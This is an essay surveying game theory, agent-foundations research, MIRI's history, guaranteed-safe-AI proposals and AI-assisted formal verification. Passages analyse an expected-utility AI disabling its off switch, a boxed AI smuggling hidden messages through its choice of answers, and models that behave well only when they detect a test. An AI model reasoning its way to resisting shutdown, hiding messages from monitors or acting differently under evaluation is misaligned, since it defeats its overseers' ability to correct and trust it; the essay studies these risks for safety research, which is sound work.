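Game theory has been especially useful where somebody can write the rules. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to you. If you bid £120 and the next-highest bid is £110, you pay £10 more than the painting is worth to you. If you bid £90 and someone else bids £95, you miss a painting that a £100 bid would have won for £95. Bidding exactly £100 is never worse than any other bid, whatever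 the other bidders do, so you don't need to guess whether they are rational.

The theorem didn't guarantee the seller a good price. When New Zealand sold radio licences this way in 1990, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, because the second-highest bid was NZ$6 and the government had set no minimum price. Designers learned from such mistakes, and in 1994 the United States began selling radio spectrum in a different kind of auction, where firms bid on many licences at once and everyone can see the prices rise.

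Matching has a similar history. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed how to produce a stable match between two groups, such as young doctors and hospitals, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Each doctor applies to their first choice, and each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and a hospital may drop someone for a better applicant. This continues until no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply. Roth, who wrote the history of the early experiments, later compared the procedures that different British regions had used for placing doctors. Those that produced stable matches survived, and most of the others collapsed. He also helped redesign the American system, and the new version came into use in the late 1990s.

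Erickson follows game theory from economics through arms control to evolutionary biology and back to economics. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied it to animal fights in 1973. Suppose two animals compete for food worth 2 points, and an injured animal loses 8. "Hawks" fight until one of them is hurt, and "doves" retreat from hawks and share with other doves. If a fraction h of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 5h points and a dove averages 1 − h. These are equal when h is 1/4. Below that fraction, hawks do better than doves and become more common, and above it they do worse and become rarer. The animals don't need to know the payoffs or reason about one another, because natural selection favours whichever behaviour leaves more offspring. Biologists can also measure how often animals fight and how much it harms them, which nobody could do for a nuclear war.

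## Agency: the search for one theory of goal-directed systems

Game theorists have used the same mathematics for missile duels, auctions and animal fights, so perhaps very different goal-directed systems have something in common that a theory could describe. Researchers in agent foundations are looking for such a theory. They use "agent" to mean, roughly, anything that can act towards goals in varied circumstances. They hope to find the right mathematical concept of an agent, then derive from it what would make a powerful agent safe.

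In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein divide the task of aligning AI into three parts. The largest covers how an agent should model the world, make decisions, reason about mathematical questions it has no time to work out, and trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two cover how to build agents that accept correction when their designers have made a mistake and how to specify what people value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates this agenda, its first, to 2014 in *2018 update our new research directions*.

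### The coherence argument

Much of this research starts from a theorem about expected utility. In the 1947 edition of their book on games, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The first condition, completeness, means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The second, transitivity, means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two concern gambles. No outcome may be infinitely better than another, and mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not reverse the agent's preference between them.

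The usual argument for expecting an AI system to meet these conditions is that it would lose money if it didn't. Suppose an AI that manages a company's vehicles prefers van A to van B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap a van for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay £1 to swap A for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has the van it started with and £3 less, and the same preferences would lead it to repeat the swaps.

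Similar tricks work against agents that break some of the other conditions. The coherence argument generalises from these cases. Training tends to remove behaviour that loses for no gain, and a capable AI might notice and correct such behaviour itself, so very capable agents should end up behaving like expected utility maximisers.

This would give such a system a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose finishing its task has a utility of 10 for an AI, being switched off has a utility of 0, and there is a 30 per cent chance that its overseers will switch it off. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 7. If disabling the switch reduces its utility by 1, doing so gives it 9. The developers could raise the utility of being switched off above 10, but then the AI would gain by provoking them into switching it off.

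### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in "There Are No Coherence Theorems" (2023) that the argument assumes completeness. An agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose an AI prefers a van to the same van with a dent, but has no preference between a boat and either van. It can't consider the boat and the undented van equally good, because then it would prefer the boat to the dented van.

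Such an agent seems open to exploitation. It might swap the van for the boat, then the boat for the dented van, and end up with something worse than it started with. Thornley proposes a rule to prevent this: the agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. It may still take the boat, but it remembers giving up the undented van, so it refuses the dented one. The rule prevents the loss without making the agent's preferences complete.

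SJ Beard repeats this objection in *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026) and offers a rule that needs no memory, which is to swap only for something strictly better. Almost any behaviour maximises something if we choose the quantity afterwards, so showing that an agent following this rule does too would not support the coherence argument. That argument needs one ranking of all outcomes, which incomplete preferences don't provide.

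John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a more serious difficulty in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They treat gaps in an agent's preferences as disagreements between its parts, each of which has a veto. Suppose an agent has two parts, and a coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two swaps it is offered. One swap is worth 10 to the first part and −1 to the second, and the other is the reverse. Without an agreement, the part that would lose will veto whichever swap comes up. If both parts agree today to accept either swap, each expects to gain (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. The agent therefore has a reason to fill some of its gaps, though how many depends on the choices it expects to face.

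Thornley wants to use the gaps in an AI's preferences. An AI with no preference between being switched off sooner and later would have no reason to give anything up to change when it happens. In 2024 he and several colleagues trained small agents in simulated grids to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while still collecting coins efficiently in each. These agents are far simpler than an AI that manages a company. Still, the proposal came from identifying exactly which assumption a theorem needed, and it led to something people could test.

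The coherence argument therefore gives capable agents a reason to avoid cycles, but it doesn't establish that they will all maximise expected utility.

### A reasoner smaller than its world

The most complete mathematical model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because the calculation never finishes. AIXI is also separate from its world. The two exchange only actions and observations, so nothing in the world can damage AIXI, copy it or read its code.

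Any real AI is part of its world. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI called this embedded agency in 2018 and listed the problems it causes. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* describes one group of these problems as how to model environments that "lack a sharp agent/environment boundary". For example, a world of ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible states. If four of the switches are the agent's memory, the memory has only 16 states, so each must represent 64 states of the world on average. Some of the facts the agent tries to represent are about the memory itself.

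The problem of trusting a successor can also be stated exactly. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only approve one with weaker axioms still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff found partial solutions in 2013. *Agent Foundations*, an index of such work on the forum LessWrong, lists articles on the problem by James Payor in May 2025 and Demski that November.

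Other researchers have tried to remove one idealisation at a time.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent doesn't know whether a far-off digit of π is a 7 until it calculates that digit, but it still needs a sensible probability for it before then.

In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues described an algorithm that sets these odds like prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays £1 if the statement turns out to be true. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30p. About one in ten of the digits calculated so far is a 7, so a trader who sold a share for every new digit would make an average of about 20p per share. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, so the price must move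 towards 10p unless somebody finds a quick way to calculate the digits.

This one condition implies, among other things, that the odds settle down over time, become consistent with one another, and often reflect a pattern long before anyone proves it. But these guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It shows that a reasoner can have sensible beliefs about mathematics it hasn't finished working out, but not how a fast reasoner could get them.

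### Functional decision theory

An AI may have to deal with copies of itself. In standard game theory, the rational choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is to defect. But if both players are the same program with the same inputs, they will make the same choice, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the calculation it is running, wherever that calculation occurs. Identical programs therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning applies when somebody predicts an AI's behaviour by running its code.

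The theory has no general account of what depends on what. To evaluate defecting, a program that in fact cooperates has to work out what would follow if a fixed calculation gave a different answer, which is rather like working out what would follow if 7 were even. Exact copies are easy to deal with, but most real cases would involve programs that different people wrote and that reason in similar ways, and nobody has a satisfactory rule for those.

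### Infra-Bayesianism

The usual guarantees for an agent that learns by updating probabilities assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An agent smaller than its world can't count on this. Starting in 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a drawbridge or go the long way round. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is down and −10 if it is up, and the long way is always worth 1. The bridge's full timetable is too complicated for the robot, but it has learned that the bridge is always down on even dates. Its hypothesis doesn't cover odd dates, so the robot keeps the whole set of possibilities for those days instead of assigning one probability, and plans for the worst of them. It therefore crosses on even dates and goes round on odd ones.

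This pessimism makes it possible to prove guarantees without a complete model of the world, but it has the drawback Ellsberg found in minimax. If the bridge is actually down on nine odd dates in ten, crossing would be worth 8 on average, and the robot gives up 7 each time until it has a hypothesis that covers those days. The approach closely resembles minimax, and in 2024 Kosoy analysed a learning problem of this type as a zero-sum game against an adversary and proved a limit on the learner's losses.

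In a more ambitious version, which treats the agent as a physical process, the agent could never prefer that a computation not take place, so it couldn't object to a simulation of somebody suffering. David Matolcsi argued in 2023 that this was a problem, and Marcus Ogren published a version without the restriction in April 2025. The exchange was healthy, but nobody has yet used the theory to build a capable AI. Few people outside the programme can follow the mathematics, and Brittany Gelb spent much of 2025 writing introductions to it.

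### Natural abstraction

Wentworth's programme is about whether an AI's concepts would match ours. If they did, people might be able to find the AI's concept of "harm" or "human" and refer to it.

Suppose a coin comes up heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and two people each watch a different set of 500 tosses. Each sees about 150 heads or about 350, so either can tell which bias the coin has. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing more about one person's tosses from the other's. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with these two properties a natural latent.

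*Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025) considers two minds that make the same predictions but may use different internal variables. If one mind uses a natural latent, it can be calculated from the other mind's variables, provided those variables account for every connection between the parts of the data. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee such a translation.

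This theorem makes a previously vague question precise. Researchers still need to find out whether trained AI systems and people make similar enough predictions, and whether the concepts that matter for safety are natural latents. The bias of a coin is a natural latent, but "harm" may not be, since people disagree about what it includes. Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues against the general idea.

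### Active inference

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston developed it. An agent has expectations about what it will observe, and an observation's surprise is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it. If a thermostat gives a 90 per cent chance to a reading near 20 degrees and 5 per cent to one near 17, the first has a surprise of 0.15 bits and the second 4.3. Surprise is often too hard to calculate, so the agent reduces a quantity called free energy instead:

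free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs about what caused the observation

Perception reduces the error, and action, such as turning on the heater, leads to less surprising observations. A related formula for planning assigns value both to reaching wanted states and to gaining information, so it covers both exploring and pursuing a goal. Researchers have used it to model behaviour and control robots.

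Critics asked why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't sit in a dark, quiet room for ever. The answer is that animals expect food and company, so an empty room would soon surprise them. This is a fair reply, but it gives expectations the role that a utility function had before. A theorist can find expectations to fit nearly any behaviour, as Taylor could find a purpose for a falling brick. Friston treats the underlying principle as mathematics that no experiment could refute, but experiments can still test a particular model of an animal or a robot. For alignment, the important task would be to find out what a particular AI "expects".

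### What happened at MIRI

Most of MIRI's changes of plan were not judgments on the theory, though they look that way because MIRI funded or employed many of the people behind this work. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy statement, its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013.

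In 2017 the institute began a separate, engineering-heavy programme and said that its work on agent foundations would continue (MIRI, 2017). Researchers on the new programme looked for a way to build AI that people could align and that did not rely on gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that trains neural networks. They kept most of their results private.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, then the executive director, described this programme as having "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the ideas behind it were to blame, and outsiders can't tell either, since little of the work is public.

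The same update described the theoretical work much more favorably. MIRI (2020) named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its most interesting public research of the year. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing an agent might do, a column for each thing its environment might do, and the resulting world in each cell. It looks like one of Ashby's tables, but Garrabrant used it to study different ways of dividing the same world into agent and environment.

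In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had made policy and communications its priority in 2023. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and politicians were more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. In June 2024 MIRI reported that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, doubted that such work could produce significant results before AI became too capable. In August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

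MIRI closed the team mainly because it judged that the research would take too long, as the British agency did when it dropped part of Safeguarded AI. MIRI's January statement also says that nobody, MIRI included, had made much progress compared with what was needed. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the fundraiser in MIRI (2025), said the team had been a "slam dunk" when it was founded and credited it with ideas that are now basic to discussions of agency. Both judgments can be right, because the team produced good theorems but after a decade nobody could use them to make a particular AI safe.

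The work continued without the institute. LessWrong's index lists meetings on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, and Dovetail, a fellowship that Alex Altair runs. Altair wrote in April 2024 about when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure, and Harwood followed in February 2025 with an article on ruling out lookup tables. José Faustino explained a control theory principle about when a regulator must contain a model. Cole Wyeth extended AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions in December 2025. Much of this is careful work on definitions and special cases, and some of it returns to questions that Ashby asked.

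### Should theorists of agency run experiments?

People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to do. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains why the question seems out of place to him. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he argues, we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what follows from them. The powerful agents that matter don't exist yet, would be too dangerous to experiment on, and differ from today's models in the respect he wants to understand. Researchers still need to understand information they already have. He compares the work to the theory of computation, which mathematicians developed before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

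In a long reply beneath the essay, a critic disputes nearly all of this. The critic argues that we need experiments to find out whether a piece of mathematics describes anything, and that stories about elegant theories that proved useful are misleading because nobody tells stories about the many more that didn't. Researchers can also already study people and current AI models, which are both partly agent-like. If a theory of agency doesn't help us understand either, the critic asks why we should expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI. At least one of the open questions, how far the systems we care about behave like agents at all, is plainly empirical.

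Another participant defended Altair's approach by arguing that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Schrödinger's guess that genes are an irregular crystal all came largely from thinking. The participant added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few great successes might justify many failures. The critic answered that such ideas deserved acceptance only after scientists had checked them against observations and thrown out the mistaken ones.

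The two sides are partly talking about different stages of research. A mathematician can find a good concept or check Löb's theorem without an experiment, but whether a theorem's conditions hold in a given AI is an empirical question. Wiener's prediction theory was correct, but tests on two recorded flights showed that it did no better than extrapolating a straight line. Altair's own analogy with nuclear physics, where the first reactions went mostly to plan, also favours the critic, because Enrico Fermi's group built about 30 experimental piles of uranium and graphite to take measurements before the first reactor ran in 1942.

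His point about missing agents is somewhat persuasive, since a theory of very capable systems could be right even if today's models don't fit it. It becomes less persuasive as AI systems improve, because there is more to test the theory on.

### Is agency one thing?

A general theory of agents requires principles that different kinds of agents share. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo believes such principles exist. He calls them "scale-free", meaning that they hold for large groups as well as single minds, and thinks alignment researchers can therefore learn from the social sciences.

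Beard doubts that agency is a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is and not just what we find convenient. People are bundles of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and AI agents built on language models are just as messy. Calling such a system an agent usefully summarises many facts about how it makes decisions. Beard takes this idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the same about personal identity. The danger is that we treat the summary as the system's true nature, and then assume that a more capable system must be closer to a perfect maximiser. Beard adds that describing AI systems this way might help to make them so, if the descriptions enter their training data or influence how developers train them.

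Readers raised two good objections. Some said that Beard's standard might disqualify many useful concepts in biology. Beard largely accepted this, admitting that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. Others said that companies want AI systems that can run a business or trade shares, and will build goal-directed ones whatever philosophers decide about the concept. Beard replied that markets are only part of what determines how AI develops.

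The second objection matters more for safety. Anyone worried that an AI will disable its off switch needs to know whether it plans ahead and what it is trying to achieve. Those questions are useful even if there is no sharp line between agents and everything else. But Beard is right that the answers for a very capable AI don't follow from the definition of an agent.

### A clean theory of limited agents

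People around agent foundations often say "we are confused about agency", usually to argue that companies should delay advanced AI until the mathematics is ready. Wyeth, who works in the field, gave the slogan about a 65 per cent chance of being wrong in a February 2026 essay of the same name. He argued that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts, which are probably enough to explain most of agency. He compared agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms.

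Much of the discussion was about agents with limited time and memory. Wyeth thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents and sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for limited ones. Searching a list illustrates why. To find a name among 1,000 in alphabetical order, a program that keeps halving the list needs at most ten comparisons. If the names are in no order, it may need 1,000. With enough memory to build an index first, it may need only one or two. Some general laws apply, since no method based only on comparing names can guarantee success in many fewer than ten steps, but the best program depends on the list and the machine. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined the ideal limited agent as the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment. This definition is clean but gives little idea of what that program would look like.

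One critic replied that anomalies in a theory are usually clues to a better one, as puzzles about space and time were before Einstein. Another added that a full theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed, just as relativity turns into Newton's physics at low speeds. Wyeth answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like if it existed, but doesn't show that one exists. He is right about the logic, and the record so far slightly supports his view. Logical induction, functional decision theory and infra-Bayesianism each deal with a different limit, and nobody has combined them into one theory that could be applied to a working AI.

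The participants also disagreed about how much theory alignment needs. One wanted to be able to work like a nuclear engineer, who can calculate a power station's output and radiation before building it and prepare for possible failures. Wyeth preferred to aim at narrower problems, such as how people could read what a learning system knows, or what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He pointed out that even agents built from a clear theory tend to become opaque as they run. His opponents doubted that anyone could solve the narrow problems first, because an AI that modifies itself may discard whatever part its designers had learned to control. Wyeth replied that it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to predict how an arbitrary thing will behave. For example, programmers can write programs that they are able to verify, even though no method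 can verify every possible program.

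## Guarantees: programmes to prove or estimate that an AI is safe

Programmers who want to verify a program usually design it with that in mind, but nobody designs a large neural network that way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore proposes to check what an AI system is about to do, without trying to explain how the system works. The AI sends its plan to a gatekeeper, a much simpler program that lets the AI act on the plan only if there is a proof that the plan is safe.

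The paper argues that testing can't give the same assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper expresses hope that deeper theory can make AI safer, as it did bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But AI is harder to make safe in one respect, because an AI system could search for mistakes in its engineers' calculations.

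### A proof about a reservoir

For example, an AI might control the turbines at a reservoir where the water stands at 9 metres and the dam overflows at 10. In the world model, rivers raise the level by between 0.1 and 0.5 metres an hour, and the turbines lower it by whatever amount the AI chooses. The specification is that the level must stay below 10 metres.

The AI proposes to release 0.3 metres an hour for the next four hours. In the worst case that the model allows, the level reaches

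9 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 9.8 metres

so the verifier approves the plan. Over six hours the worst case would be 10.2 metres, and the verifier would reject it. In neither case does it matter how the AI arrived at its plan.

This model gives a range for the inflow, with no rain forecast and no probabilities within the range, and the proof has to work for every value in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests treating human behaviour the same way, because an accurate and readable model of it may be impossible to write.

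Now a storm arrives and the rivers add 0.8 metres an hour. After four hours the level would be 11 metres, so the dam overflows. The proof is still correct, but it assumed that the rivers never add more than 0.5 metres an hour.

### How much the model limits the guarantee

Suppose someone proves that if the world model is right, the chance of harm is at most one in a million. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and harm might follow whenever it is, then

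chance of harm ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall bound is about 1 per cent, 10,000 times worse than the proved one. A better proof hardly changes this:

| Proved bound if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.0101% |

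These are upper limits, and a wrong model often does no harm. But the proof can't show how often, because it assumes the model is correct.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a similar calculation in a footnote. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in 10,000, that minimum is 99.8 per cent for a day, 98.3 per cent for a week and 42 per cent for a year. Short plans are therefore much easier to guarantee. But renewing a one-day guarantee 365 times doesn't improve the figure for the year unless each renewal also catches some of the model's errors.

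The specification can be wrong too. A limit of 10 metres is easy to write down, but a chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about where harm begins. The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 to level 7. Hand-written rules for a few simple properties are at level 3, while level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. Level 3 is enough for a dam, but reaching level 7 would mean solving a much larger version of the criterion problem, which RAND's analysts failed to solve.

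The paper requires a specification that can be satisfied completely, which is an improvement on maximising a score. An AI that has to keep the water below 10 metres can stop lowering it once it is below 10, whereas one that scored higher for every further centimetre would have a reason to drain the reservoir.

### Can anyone model the dangers that matter?

Some supporters had promised more. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They imagined DNA synthesis machines that would not run without a proof of safety. But a proof shows only that something is impossible in a model of the world, so an AI might still be able to do it if the model is wrong.

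Andrew Dickson's long 2024 critique centres on this distinction. For example, the engineers who landed the Perseverance rover on Mars used a verification tool that could rule out errors in the landing computer's design, but not a defective transistor or problems in the Martian atmosphere. In one analysis of earlier Mars probes, software accounted for about a fifth of the risk of failure, so perfect software would have left most of the risk in place.

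Dickson thought the most serious AI threats were far harder to model than a landing. He argued that to predict precisely how a new virus affects people, researchers would have to simulate it in a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes.

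He also doubted that people could use such proofs to reassure one another. A laboratory that buys a DNA machine with a proof of safety has to check that the machine matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. The range of inflows at the reservoir, for example, is accurate if it is wide enough. For a virus, Ammann proposes that researchers check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current abilities.

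The test is far more practical than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had already mentioned another, using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into a cell. Omohundro gave a simpler answer in the discussion beneath Ammann's article. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine rejects all others. This removes most of the biology from the proof and leaves it to the board.

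*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. It argues that an AI that could seize control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. That seems right, but people might not be able to read such a model, because it might exist only in the weights of the AI they were trying to check.

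### Monitors, backups and boxes

Ammann's better defence is that safety need not depend on the proof alone. In the storm, a monitor would detect after an hour that the rivers had added 0.8 metres, which was impossible under the model, and that the level was 9.5 metres. The monitor would then turn off the AI and hand over to a simple backup controller, which would open the spillway. If the turbines and spillway together can remove 1 metre an hour, the level would start to fall.

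With this arrangement, the verifier has to prove only that the AI's next step or two will leave the reservoir in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the whole plan is safe. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. It doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open-ended as conversation.

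Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, replied in a comment on the article that planning for monitors would be pointless if anyone believed there was a guarantee. He also complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. He called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this was unfair, since the proposal was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

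The point about monitors is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but it is a weak argument against using monitors, since the 1 per cent in the calculation above is a good reason to have one. The complaint about scope is stronger. Ammann wants the method to handle AI systems that may be able to manipulate the people they talk to, and one reader asked what a cautious but accurate model of human psychology would look like.

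Ammann's plan is to keep such an AI in a box and restrict its output. If a problem has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other exists, then the AI can only give that answer or withhold it. That choice communicates at most one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. But most useful work has many acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules are acceptable, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits, and a long report could carry millions. The box is therefore safest for tasks that give the AI the least freedom, which are only a small part of what companies want AI to do.

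### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA set out to test the complete design. According to Ammann, the original thesis in early 2024 was that the programme would show leading AI systems doing valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its programme, worth £18 million. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams, because each of the last four or five leading models had been better than he had predicted. In an interview with ARIA, he recalls that one colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's chief executive agreed soon afterwards.

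The revised thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme will focus first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and water systems now depend. Ammann writes that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient now that consensus on gatekeepers is less likely.

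The loss of that consensus matters more for AI safety than the faster progress in AI, which only meant that ARIA could get the same skills without paying for them. A gatekeeper cannot constrain developers who choose not to use it, so without the consensus even a perfect gatekeeper would protect people from only some AI systems. Better tools for verifying infrastructure are useful with or without the consensus, but they are a less ambitious goal.

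The programme still has one very ambitious aim, which Ammann calls a "meta-ontology": a single framework that can express and combine the different mathematical languages engineers use. A model of a power grid, for example, has to cover software that moves in discrete steps, currents that vary continuously, weather that follows rough probabilities, and people whose behaviour may not follow any known probabilities. Each of these has its own mathematical language. The hope is to build the framework from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and fit together.

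Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which led to the query language SQL. The comparison is reasonable, because the relational model is a general language that succeeded. But a database can hold false entries, and people could likewise use a universal modelling language to write a precise but completely wrong model of a grid. Others could then read and dispute the model's assumptions, which is a benefit, but someone would still have to measure the grid to check them. Cyberneticians also hoped for one language across many fields, though theirs was mostly a shared vocabulary. This one has to work on a computer, so its designers will be able to tell which systems it can't express.

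How much the AI agents can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. The programme's open questions therefore include Ammann's question of whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the programme's original purpose.

### Proofs about software

Formal methods have advanced fastest where the world model is easiest to get right. Apart from rare faults, a processor does what its manual specifies because people designed it to. A proof about a program therefore needs much less guesswork about the world than a proof about a biological virus.

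Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Ammann notes that verified components of this kind held up when expert attackers tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter, in an American military research programme.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had escaped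 notice for years, and in some cases fixed them before finishing the proof.

This kind of testing can miss an input that an attacker could use, whereas a proof covers every possible input. An input of 100 bytes can take 256¹⁰⁰ values, which is more than 10²⁴⁰, and no computer could try more than a minute fraction of them.

A proof also doesn't require anyone to trust the AI that wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because a small and carefully verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof. Kleppmann forecast in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. By November 2026 Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thought it hard to deny that this had happened. The speed of the change also supports Dalrymple's decision to cancel the specialised models,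 since a general model was writing proofs on this scale 11 months later.

The guarantees are narrow, however. In a typical case, Anthropic proved that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error. The proof applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one family of processors, with inputs up to a set size. A library that passes could still calculate the wrong answer, because the proof covers only memory errors.

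Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that people must state a property before they can verify it. Wayne teaches TLA+, a language for describing how a system may change over time, and gives the example of traffic lights at a junction. It is easy to state in TLA+ that at most one light is green at any time. But a junction where every light stays red for ever also satisfies this property, so the designer must think to add that each light eventually turns green. Keles is optimistic about the field but isn't very reassured to hear that somebody has "formally verified" a system, because people use the phrase for so many different things.

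None of these proofs is about how Claude behaves. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Readers of Ammann's article replied that the two are connected, because secure software would make it harder for a hostile government to steal a powerful model. That is a good reason to verify software, but secure software would protect a badly aligned model just as well as a safe one.

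### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, studies the inside of the network. It wants reliable estimates of how often a model will do something catastrophic, but doesn't insist on proof.

Testing is a poor way to get such estimates. If a failure happens once in a million trials, a tester needs about 3 million independent trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, because the chance of missing it in N trials is (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, no number of trials is enough.

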